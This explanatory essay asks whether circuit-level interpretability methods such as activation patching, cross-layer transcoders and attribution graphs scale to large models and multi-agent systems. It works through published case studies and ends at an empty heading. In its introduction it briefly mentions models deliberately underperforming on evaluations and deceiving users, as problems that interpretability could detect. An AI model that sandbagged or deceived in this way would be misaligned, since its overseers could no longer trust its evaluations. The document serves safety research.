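# Whether Circuit-Level Interpretability Can Scale to Large Models and Multi-Agent Systems

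## Circuits, features and the meanings of scale

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of artificial intelligence research, try to explain what a neural network does by how it works inside. Training sets the network's parameters, the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers design the training procedure, but they do not write the resulting computation and seldom know what it is. Researchers therefore look for circuits, which are sets of parts and the connections between them that carry out an identifiable piece of the computation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) set out this programme for networks that classify images, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) extended it to language models, beginning with toy models of at most two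 layers. How far the approach can extend beyond toy models is still an open question.

The answer matters most to people who want to check a model's reasoning from the inside. Tests of behaviour cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, list problems that such tests may miss, including a model that deliberately underperforms on an evaluation. A model's own explanation is a poor substitute. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computations behind the output. Following the computation itself would provide a separate source of evidence, but capable models are large, so a method that works only on small ones would not help much. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding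 AI from the Inside*, fear that the gap between what models can do and how well people understand their workings will widen as models grow.

### From tokens to probabilities

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and this vector starts the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer then reads from the residual stream and adds its result to it. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel. At any point it is the sum of the original vector and everything the layers have written so far, and it does no processing of its own. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

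Two kinds of component do the writing. Attention heads move information between positions. For the token at position $i$, a head computes a weight $A_{ij}$ for that position and each earlier one, and then adds

$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

to the stream, where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices fixed by training. The weights settle where the information comes from, and the matrices settle what the head copies. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) work on each position separately. An MLP layer reads the stream, computes the outputs of its neurons, each of them a single number, and writes a weighted combination of them back. It typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The numbers that any of these parts produce on a given input are its activations.

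After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_k$ into probabilities $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_m e^{z_m}$. The software running the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A long answer therefore takes many runs, and each run's input includes the tokens produced by the earlier ones.

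### Features, superposition and dictionaries

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to use as units of explanation. Olah and colleagues describe one in an image model that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings, which researchers cannot study one at a time. Olah and colleagues therefore build their explanations from features. A feature is a direction in the space of a model's activations that stands for a recognisable concept or role, such as "this text is in French". Only some features line up with single neurons.

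A circuit in their sense consists of features and the weights that connect them. Other researchers define circuits more coarsely. In *MechRL* (2026), the nodes are whole attention heads and MLP layers, and the edges carry one component's output to another's input. Coarse circuits are easier to find, but they show more about where a computation happens than about what it is.

To explain why a neuron would have several meanings, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) develops the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but it has room for far more that are nearly perpendicular. Because these directions overlap slightly, reading one feature also picks up a little of the others, which is called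 interference. Interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active on any one input.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, which stores two features in one number. Each feature is 0 or 1, and the stored number is $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ means the first feature is on, and a negative $h$ means the second is. This fails only when both are on, because then $h = 0$, just as when both are off. If each feature is on in 1% of inputs, independently of the other, the failure occurs once in ten thousand inputs. However, a neuron with several meanings does not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues note that rotating two perpendicular features also makes every neuron respond to both, even when there are no more features than neurons. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the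 superposition hypothesis is true or merely useful.

If superposition does occur, the features have to be dug out. Researchers do this with a dictionary, a learned set of features that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few active items:

$$x = \sum_i a_i(x)\, d_i + e(x)$$

Here the $d_i$ are the feature directions, the $a_i(x)$ are their strengths on this input, nearly all zero, and $e(x)$ is the part the dictionary failed to reconstruct. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild the same activations it receives. A transcoder learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, so it stands in for a step of the computation. Cross-layer transcoders do this across many layers and supply the features for attribution graphs, which are diagrams of what contributed to a single output. All of these methods leave some error $e(x)$. A larger dictionary can reduce it, with tradeoffs,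 but Sharkey and colleagues observe that the limit of this process is a dictionary with one entry for every data point, which would explain very little.

### Ablation and patching, with an example

Finding that a feature or head is active on some input does not show that the model uses it. One way to test this is ablation, in which researchers set the component's activation to zero or to its average and observe how the output changes. An ablation can show that a component matters without showing what information it carries. If ablating a head stops the model from correctly completing a sentence with a name, the head may have carried the right name, the fact that a name should come next, or only the fact that the sentence is in English.

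Patching is more selective, because it replaces the activation with one from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, discuss prompts of the following type, in which a single name differs:

- Prompt A: "John and Mary went to the shop. John gave the milk to"
- Prompt B: "John and Mary went to the shop. Mary gave the milk to"

The natural next word is "Mary" for A and "John" for B. The numbers below are invented and, for simplicity, treat the two names as the only possible answers. The probability of "Mary" is then $p = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

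1. Run the model on A and save its activations. Say $\Delta = 2$, so "Mary" has a probability of 0.88.
2. Run it on B. Say $\Delta = -2$, so "Mary" has a probability of 0.12.
3. Run it on B again, but overwrite the output of one attention head at the last position with the output saved from A. Everything downstream of the head recomputes as usual. Say $\Delta$ is now $-0.5$, which gives "Mary" a probability of 0.38.

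Copying one activation raised the probability by 26 percentage points. The two prompts differ only in who gives the milk, so the head must carry some information that depends on the giver. In logits, the patch covered 1.5 of the 4 units that separate the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust the logit difference more than the probability, and this example shows why. The same increase of 1.5 units starting from $\Delta = 2$ would raise the probability from 0.88 to 0.97, only 9 points, although the component would have contributed exactly as much.

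The direction of copying also matters. Patching from A into B tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the answer "Mary", while patching from B into A tests whether it is necessary for keeping that answer. A necessity test misses two heads that each carry enough information on their own, because corrupting either one changes nothing, and a sufficiency test misses two heads that the model needs together, because restoring either one changes nothing. Patching in either direction also can't detect the part of the model that determines that a name should come next, because it only tests the difference between the prompts, and a name should come next in both.

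### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

A circuit diagram can look convincing and still be wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which describe the mechanism the model actually uses. Researchers often conflate the two. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights the words a model supposedly used to reach its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this tool because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached them. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that measurements of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. They also doubt that any explanation will ever be perfectly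 faithful, because every explanation leaves something out, so they call for measuring faithfulness by degree.

For circuits, patching supplies one. In the version used in *MechRL*, researchers leave the circuit's own connections alone, overwrite all the others with activations from a corrupted prompt, and compare the resulting next-token probabilities with those of the intact model. They express the gap as a Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they agree. The score is then

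$$f = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{circuit}}}{D_{\text{empty}}}$$

where $D_{\text{empty}}$ is the gap after overwriting every connection. A perfect match scores 1 and an empty circuit scores 0.

This is a test of outputs, and it falls short of the definition. A pupil who has memorised the addition table up to ten plus ten will give the same answers on it as one who has learned how to add, and only a sum from outside the table can tell them apart. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) raises this problem for circuits, where a score based on outputs can favour the worse of two candidates. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, hold that even a successful patch needs further evidence before it supports a claim of faithfulness. Shi and colleagues reserve the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for an account that correctly predicts the results of changes it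 was not fitted to. This standard is demanding, but it is the one that matters to an inspector who has to anticipate behaviour nobody has yet seen.

### What "scale" can mean

The question of whether circuit analysis scales can be understood in at least four ways, and a method can scale in one sense but not in another. The computing and human labour required also differ for each.

Scale usually means size: more parameters, more layers, more heads and a wider residual stream. Elhage and colleagues contrast their two-layer toy models with OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 96 layers. Since a component can read what any component in an earlier layer wrote, $n$ components allow up to $n(n-1)/2$ direct connections, or 4,950 for a hundred components and about 50 million for ten thousand. Testing each connection separately takes one run of the model, and each run takes more compute in a bigger model, so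 the two increases multiply. Fast approximations to patching help, but *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes the compute needed for fine-grained causal analysis as growing prohibitive beyond 100 billion parameters, which forces researchers to trade detail for feasibility. Dictionaries also take a lot of compute. Sharkey and colleagues note that a dictionary usually has more parameters than the layer it describes, and they could not say whether its relative compute requirements rise or fall as models grow.

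The behaviour to be explained can also grow while the model stays the same. Choosing between "Mary" and "John" takes one token, but repairing a computer program may take thousands, with early decisions shaping later ones through the text itself. Barez and colleagues list behaviour spread over many tokens among the things mechanistic analysis handles badly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) points out that real behaviour involves many circuits at once, and that working out how they combine is much harder than understanding each alone. Long answers also make patching harder, because it works best with two prompts that match word for word except at one place, and two long answers rarely stay aligned once they start to differ. A skilled person then has to spend time deciding which parts of the text to examine closely.

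Another ambition is to explain a larger share of the model. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a circuit that contains 1% of the components and recovers 80% of the performance on a task. Such a circuit would explain most of that performance but leave nearly all of the model unexplained. Olah and colleagues knowingly accepted this limit because claims about a small circuit can be tested in ways that claims about a whole network cannot. How much of the model needs explaining depends on the purpose. Watching for one kind of bad behaviour may require only a few well-understood features, but showing that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its users would require a nearly full inventory of its mechanisms. Labour matters most when the goal is broad coverage. Olah and colleagues reported spending thousands of hours on individual neurons in image models. Software can now identify the components involved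 in a given task, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that it does not explain what those components do.

Last, the number of models can grow. A multi-agent system consists of several model instances, alike or different, that act and exchange messages over time. Ten agents that can all write to one another have 90 one-way channels. Copies of one model share their parameters, so a single dictionary can serve them all, although each copy reads different text and has different activations. Different models each need their own dictionary, and the analyst needs some way of matching features between them. A circuit, as defined above, lies inside one network, but a cause in a multi-agent system can start in one model's activations, pass through a written message and affect another model many turns later. An analyst could have a faithful circuit for every output and still not know why the group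 settled on a bad plan. To test an explanation, the analyst would have to rerun the whole exchange several times after each patch, because random token sampling makes each run different.

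## How circuit tracing explains one output

Explaining a long answer or a conversation between agents has to start with single tokens. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that produces an attribution graph for one prompt and one output token. The researchers developed it at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and tested it mainly on an 18-layer research model before applying it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They build a copy of the model, replacing its MLP layers with more readable parts, then trace the computation in the copy. This makes the graphs much easier to read, but the copy might not work the way the original does, so the graphs need checking.

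### Replacing the MLP layers

The readable parts come from a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, which has a set of features for each layer of the model. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, at one token position, then the activations of that layer's features are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^\ell\right)$$

The encoder matrix $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ has one row per feature, and multiplying it by $x^\ell$ measures how strongly the stream points in each feature's direction. JumpReLU sets every result below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. So $a^\ell$ is a long list of numbers, nearly all zero.

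The features then have to reproduce what the MLP layers write. If $y^\ell$ is the true output of the MLP at layer $\ell$, the CLT's reconstruction of it is

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The decoder matrix $W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the vectors that the features of layer $\ell'$ contribute to the MLP output at layer $\ell$. A feature at layer 3 has a separate vector for each layer from layer 3 to the last.

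Letting features write to many layers shortens the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs with per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer, on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The per-layer graph had a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. The CLT graph is easier to read, but it doesn't show that Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other in turn, as they did in the per-layer graph. If the original model does this too, the CLT graph is unfaithful on that point.

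Training minimises the sum of two losses. One penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the other penalises features for being active:

$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \right\rVert^2$$

$$L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c \,\lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^\ell\right)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $N$ is the number of features per layer, and $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ is all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors joined into one vector. The researchers choose $\lambda$, which sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy, and $c$, which sets how quickly the penalty levels off. Because tanh rises from 0 and flattens out at 1, the penalty roughly counts the active features instead of adding up their strengths. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vectors because training could otherwise lower it by shrinking every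 activation and lengthening the decoder vectors to match, without changing the reconstruction.

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active on each token. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, would take about 210 hours on one H100 processor for the 2-billion-parameter version and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. The larger version would take 18 times as long partly because the estimate assumes more features and more training text for it. Each model's CLT has to be trained only once and can then be used for any prompt.

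With the CLT in place of the MLP layers, the copy can run on its own. Ameisen and colleagues measured how often its most likely next token matched the original's. To leave out easy tokens, they used only those that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The copy with the largest CLT matched on 50% of these tokens and got the rest wrong, though the test is harsh because an error in one layer changes the input to every later layer.

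### Computing and pruning the graph

A copy that often picks a different token cannot explain why the original picked the one it did. So the researchers correct the copy separately for each prompt they study:

- They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention weights and hold the copy's weights fixed at those values.
- They do the same with normalisation. Before a component reads the residual stream, the model divides the vector by a measure of its size, and the copy uses the recorded measure.
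- They add whatever the CLT got wrong back into each reconstructed MLP output. In the graph, these corrections are the error nodes, which feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own.

The corrected copy is constructed to give exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. The match is therefore no evidence that the two work in the same way.

Freezing attention and normalisation makes the arithmetic simple. Once they are constants, everything that happens between one feature and the next is addition and multiplication by fixed matrices. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already exploited this, using transcoders to get a graph that is exactly linear for a given input. In such a graph, the contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is a single number:

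$$E_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(d_s^{\,\ell}\right)^{\top} J_\ell\; r_t$$

The edge weight $E_{s \to t}$ is the source feature's activation $a_s$ times a "virtual weight" $w_{s \to t}$, so called because it is not a parameter of the model. The source and target features are at layers $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$. The vector $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is what the source writes at layer $\ell$ per unit of activation, and $r_t$, the target's row of the encoder matrix, is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J_\ell$ combines every path from the source's output at layer $\ell$ to the target's input, both directly along the residual stream and through frozen attention heads.

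Suppose the source has an activation of 4 and the virtual weight is 0.5, so the edge weight is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the target feature's other incoming edges are 1.5 and −1, its total input is 2.5, and it is active if 2.5 is above its threshold. The incoming edges, including any from error nodes, add up to the feature's whole input.

The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the errors and the most likely output tokens. The software runs one backward pass for each target node, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, too many to read.

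To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues measure how much each node influences the output through all paths, including long ones. They take the absolute values of the edge weights and scale them so that each node's inputs sum to 1. If $M$ is the resulting matrix, then $M$ contains the influence over one step, $M^2$ over two steps, and so on, and the total is

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

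where $I$ is the identity matrix. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for 98% of what remains. Typically this leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so people have to do the rest.

### The acronym DAG

One worked example in *Circuit Tracing* is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with the single token "DAG" with 99% probability. The organisation is fictional, so the model is unlikely to have memorised its acronym.

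The researchers begin by labelling features, mostly by reading the texts on which each one is most active. One feature is active on "digital" and similar words such as "digitize". Another is active on many different tokens, but "dag" always comes next, so they label it "say DAG". Then they group features that do the same job on this prompt. Three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but all that matters here is that the word starts with a D, so the researchers treat them as one "supernode". The automatic grouping methods they tried could not produce all the groups they needed.

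The simplified graph has three main paths, one for each word that supplies a letter. "Digital" features activate features for saying a D, "Analytics" features activate features for saying an A in second place, and "Group" features activate features for saying a final G. The D and A paths meet in "say DA" features, and all three paths lead to "say DAG" features and then the output. Each word also has a direct edge to the output, and features for being inside an acronym also contribute to it.

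The full graph is messier. For one of the "say DA" features, the two largest inputs are a "digital" feature (0.098) and an "Analytics" feature (0.083), but the next largest is an error node (0.071), which represents something the CLT failed to reconstruct. "National" has hardly any influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the attention weights, which the method holds fixed.

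The researchers tested the graph by reversing the sign of the "Group" features' activations in the original model, with attention still frozen. The probability of "DAG" fell from 99% to 1%. The most likely output became "ADA", at 85%, followed by tokens such as "DAM" and "DAN". This matches the graph's prediction that the output would lose the G but keep the D and the A.

This kind of test is fairly easy to pass. Setting features to zero is often not enough to change the output, so the researchers multiply them by −1 or a more negative number. The "say A" supernode, for example, had an appreciable effect only at −5 times its normal value. They also try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. And with attention frozen, an intervention is almost bound to confirm a direct edge between two features, because it measures the same linear effect used to build the graph.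 Effects further downstream are a better test, so in this example the change from "DAG" to "ADA" is stronger evidence than any drop in the "say G" features.

### How well the graphs match the model

Ameisen and colleagues also measured the quality of the graphs more generally, and two of their scores measure how much of a graph consists of errors. Completeness is the average share of a node's input that comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes, with more weight on the nodes that matter most for the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be followed all the way back to the prompt.

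For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", the CLT graph explaining the next token, "telephone", had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The graph from per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features had scores of 0.78 and 0.37. The two kinds of graph explain a single step about equally well, but unexplained input accumulates along a path. If each step is 80% explained, a two-step path is 64% explained and a four-step path is 41% explained. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

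Pruning lowers these scores because it turns everything it removes into unexplained input. On another acronym prompt, pruning at the default setting cut the graph from 236 nodes to 55 and its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. The paper's diagrams are smaller still, and the researchers chose not to score them because the diagrams omit "boring" but necessary parts.

A graph with low error can still be unfaithful, so the researchers also compared predicted effects with observed ones. For 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph, one at a time, and recorded how the activations of later features changed. The graph's measure of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the size of these changes, where 1 would mean it always put them in the right order. This is good evidence that the graphs identify the connections that matter. It barely tests whether they get the size of an effect right,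 and it doesn't test its direction, because both measures ignore the sign.

The most demanding check is to disturb the original model and the corrected copy in the same way and compare what happens in later layers. One layer on, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded over later layers, and many layers downstream the copy predicted the original poorly. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations more accurately, but they made the directions of the changes slightly less faithful and the sizes much worse. Ameisen and colleagues think that the frozen normalisation may cause the errors in size. This is a problem for scaling because adding features can improve the reconstruction without bringing the copy's mechanism any closer to the original's.

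### Errors, inactive features and narrow features

On some prompts, error nodes dominate the graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, which the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. They point out that such text is unlike most of what a CLT is trained on, but an inspector is likely to care about prompts of this kind.

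The graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity is the explanation. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and things suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model made up an answer, one has to know why the "can't answer" features were off, but the graph contains only features that were on. Including all the inactive features would add tens of millions. The workaround was to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and focus on features that were active in at least one of the two. This works if one already has an idea of what to compare, but part of the method's appeal is that it is meant to need no hypothesis in advance.

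Features can be too narrow as well. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the dictionary grew. This narrowness is part of the reason researchers group features by hand. It also makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism, since each may activate different members of the same group.

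Connections between features can also be read straight from the CLT without using individual prompts, because its encoder and decoder vectors are the same for every input, but these connections include interference. Millions of features share one residual stream, so nearly every pair has some virtual weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. Even among the largest positive weights (beyond the 99.9999th percentile), a significant proportion joined features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Weighting each connection by how often both features are active removes much of this noise. But it also removes cases where one feature reliably switches another off, because those two are never active together either.

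### Explaining attention

Frozen attention causes a different kind of failure, in which the graph is correct but useless. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from features on the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", which shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" was in the prompt. It doesn't show why the attention heads took information from that word and not from another. Earlier methods could explain this for two-layer models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method is a step back in this respect.

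The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question that asked when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options. The graph traced the answer "B" to the token "B" in the list of options but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of what was missing. Before an attention head computes its weights, it computes a score for each pair of positions, and the softmax function then turns the scores into weights. Leaving aside some details of scaling and position, the score is

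$$s_{ij} = x_i^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_j$$

where $x_i$ is the residual stream at the position that receives information (the query), $x_j$ is the stream at the position that may supply it (the key), and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix fixed by training. A dictionary rewrites each of these vectors as a sum of features $d$ with activations $a$. Substituting the sums and multiplying out gives

$$s_{ij} = \sum_m \sum_n a_m(x_i)\, a_n(x_j)\; d_m^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, d_n + \text{(terms with errors and biases)}$$

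Each term belongs to a pair of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. A large positive term means that the pair raised the score.

The number of terms grows with the square of the number of active features. With 100 active features at each position, a head has 10,000 terms for one pair of positions. A prompt of 100 tokens has 5,050 pairs of positions, so each head has about 50 million terms. Kamath and colleagues keep this manageable by sorting the terms by size and examining only heads that matter for the graph.

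Those heads are hard to find with CLT features, because information can travel between two features many layers apart through any chain of heads in between, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between adjacent layers. Each edge then passes through at most one layer of attention, so they could compute how much each head contributes to it. But sparse autoencoders do not replace the MLP layers, so the edges through those layers are no longer exactly linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

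The extension worked on both examples. At the first "Sally", a group of heads combines query features for first names with key features for titles such as "Aunt", which gives "Sally" features that mark it as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads give high scores to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues steered the "name of an aunt or uncle" features negatively within the score computation of selected heads (3% to 10% of the total). The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They needed that many heads because others downstream partly compensated. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, steering fewer than half as many was enough.

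In the multiple-choice example, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. Moving these features to one of the wrong options changed the model's answer. But the researchers could trace the "correct answer" features only as far back as features for 1945 and for the end of the war. Error nodes hid the rest, so the graph now explains how the model selects the option it has marked as correct, but not how it works out which option is correct.

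The decomposition also covers only the attention scores, not the final weights, so researchers still have to look by hand for cases where a position gets a high weight because the other positions have low scores. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead looks for a small number of interpretable dimensions in the space where queries and keys interact, which might avoid listing every pair of features.

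### Open tools and a test on a known circuit

Outsiders cannot see inside Anthropic's commercial models, but the software released with Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) lets them make attribution graphs for open models, either with their own code or on the website Neuronpedia. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library behind the software and reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters. A later release of the library lists transcoders for models with up to 27 billion parameters, though most of those for the larger models are per-layer transcoders, which produce longer paths. The software runs on these models, but that does not mean anyone has checked the resulting graphs.

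Hanna and colleagues used the library to repeat a finding from Claude 3.5 Haiku on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Given "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin", and its graph includes features for Texas as an intermediate step. The researchers multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set features for California to ten times their original value. The most likely answer changed from "Austin", at 44%, to "Sacramento", at 30%. Finding the same intermediate step in a different company's model is encouraging. However, interventions this strong are better evidence that the features can control the answer than of how much they normally contribute to it.

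Longer prompts remain a problem for the library because they activate more features, which soon makes the table of edges too big. Hanna and colleagues also do not know how to combine graphs for individual prompts into one account of how a model performs a task.

None of these examples could be checked against a known mechanism. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* comes closer to allowing that check. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a CLT with 589,824 features on GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI. On average, 79 features were active at a time, and the copy's token accuracy was 59%, in line with Anthropic's results. The test prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where any number above 11 is a sensible continuation. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had already found neurons in GPT-2 Small that perform this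 comparison. Given the starting year, these neurons lower the logits of earlier years and raise those of later ones.

The CLT found relevant features without being told about any of this. Several were active just before the larger numbers in a series, including years, prices and percentages, and one also responded to a date in Roman numerals. Goodfire also found features for odd and even numbers, which it had not expected. But the neurons compare the two years over a wide range, whereas the CLT seems to divide the comparison among features that each handle part of it. The most influential feature for the answer "18" promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it would raise the logit of 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another contributed only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714, and it favoured numbers from about 10 to 30. Goodfire picked the clearest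 features by hand from the graph of a single prompt, so a broader selection might resemble the neurons more closely. The CLT may also reach similar outputs by a different decomposition, which its sparsity and token accuracy would not reveal.

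## Case studies of circuits in models of increasing size

Goodfire could compare its graph with a known mechanism only because other researchers had already worked out that mechanism by hand. Manual analyses began with very small models, and in most early analyses the parts of a circuit are whole attention heads and MLP layers.

### From two layers to 70 billion parameters

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in their two-layer toy models. An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Suppose a text contains "Ms Okafor" and later "Ms", with each word a single token. At every position, a head in the first layer has written which token came just before. At the second "Ms", the induction head in the second layer attends to the position whose previous token was "Ms", finds "Okafor" there and raises its logit. The toy models had no MLP layers, so the researchers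 could read much of this mechanism from the weights. According to Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Catherine Olsson and colleagues later found that induction heads are not limited to toy models and form after about 2 to 5 billion tokens of training in models of every size they examined.

In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues described a larger circuit in GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters. It completes the kind of sentence used earlier to illustrate patching, in which John gives something to Mary and the missing word is her name. This task is known as indirect object identification. The circuit has three steps:

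1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pass this information to the last position and steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Patching supported each step, but the model was more complicated than the diagram. When the researchers disabled some heads, others compensated, so patching one head could understate its usual role. Other heads lowered the logit of the correct name and made the model slightly worse at the task.

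In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied these methods to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 Small. They chose exam-style multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark because only the large model in the family could answer them. Guessing among the four options would score 25%. The 1-billion-parameter version scored 25%, the 7-billion version 26% and the 70-billion version 68%. The 7-billion version scored 32% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers' texts instead of their letters, so it seems to have had some of the knowledge but not the skill of matching an answer to its letter. Lieberum and colleagues studied only this matching skill, not how the model knows the answer.

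Chinchilla has 80 layers of 64 heads each. The researchers computed how much each head and each MLP layer added directly to the logit of the correct letter, and found that 45 of these 5,200 components supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. To test these components, they ran the model on one question and replaced the outputs of all 45 with their outputs on another question that had a different answer. This recovered most of the model's accuracy, measured against the second question's answer. The result is good evidence that these components deliver the answer, although the researchers had picked them for their direct effect on the output, which made this result likely. The test provides little evidence about the earlier stages of the computation.

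The most interesting components were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last position to the letter of the correct option and copy it. A letter comes before the text of its option, and attention only carries information forwards, so the position of the letter B cannot contain information about option B's text. "Content gatherer" heads therefore bring information from the correct option's text to the last position, where the correct letter heads use it to pick the matching letter. Lieberum and colleagues did not verify every connection in this account.

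They then asked what the correct letter heads respond to, and guessed that it was something like "the Nth item in a list". On ordinary questions, they could compress the vectors that the heads compare to three dimensions without loss of performance. If the guess were right, this compressed version should also work with other labels. It worked when they changed the punctuation between options. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, it recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads apparently respond partly to an item's place in the list and partly to the familiar letters.

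Finding the components worked well at 600 times the size, but explaining them worked less well. Lieberum and colleagues described the heads' operation in short pseudocode, but warned that its variable names were only roughly right and that the missing details would probably matter for unusual labels such as 1, 2, C and D. They also had no good explanation for why the two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when patched.

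### Claude 3.5 Haiku

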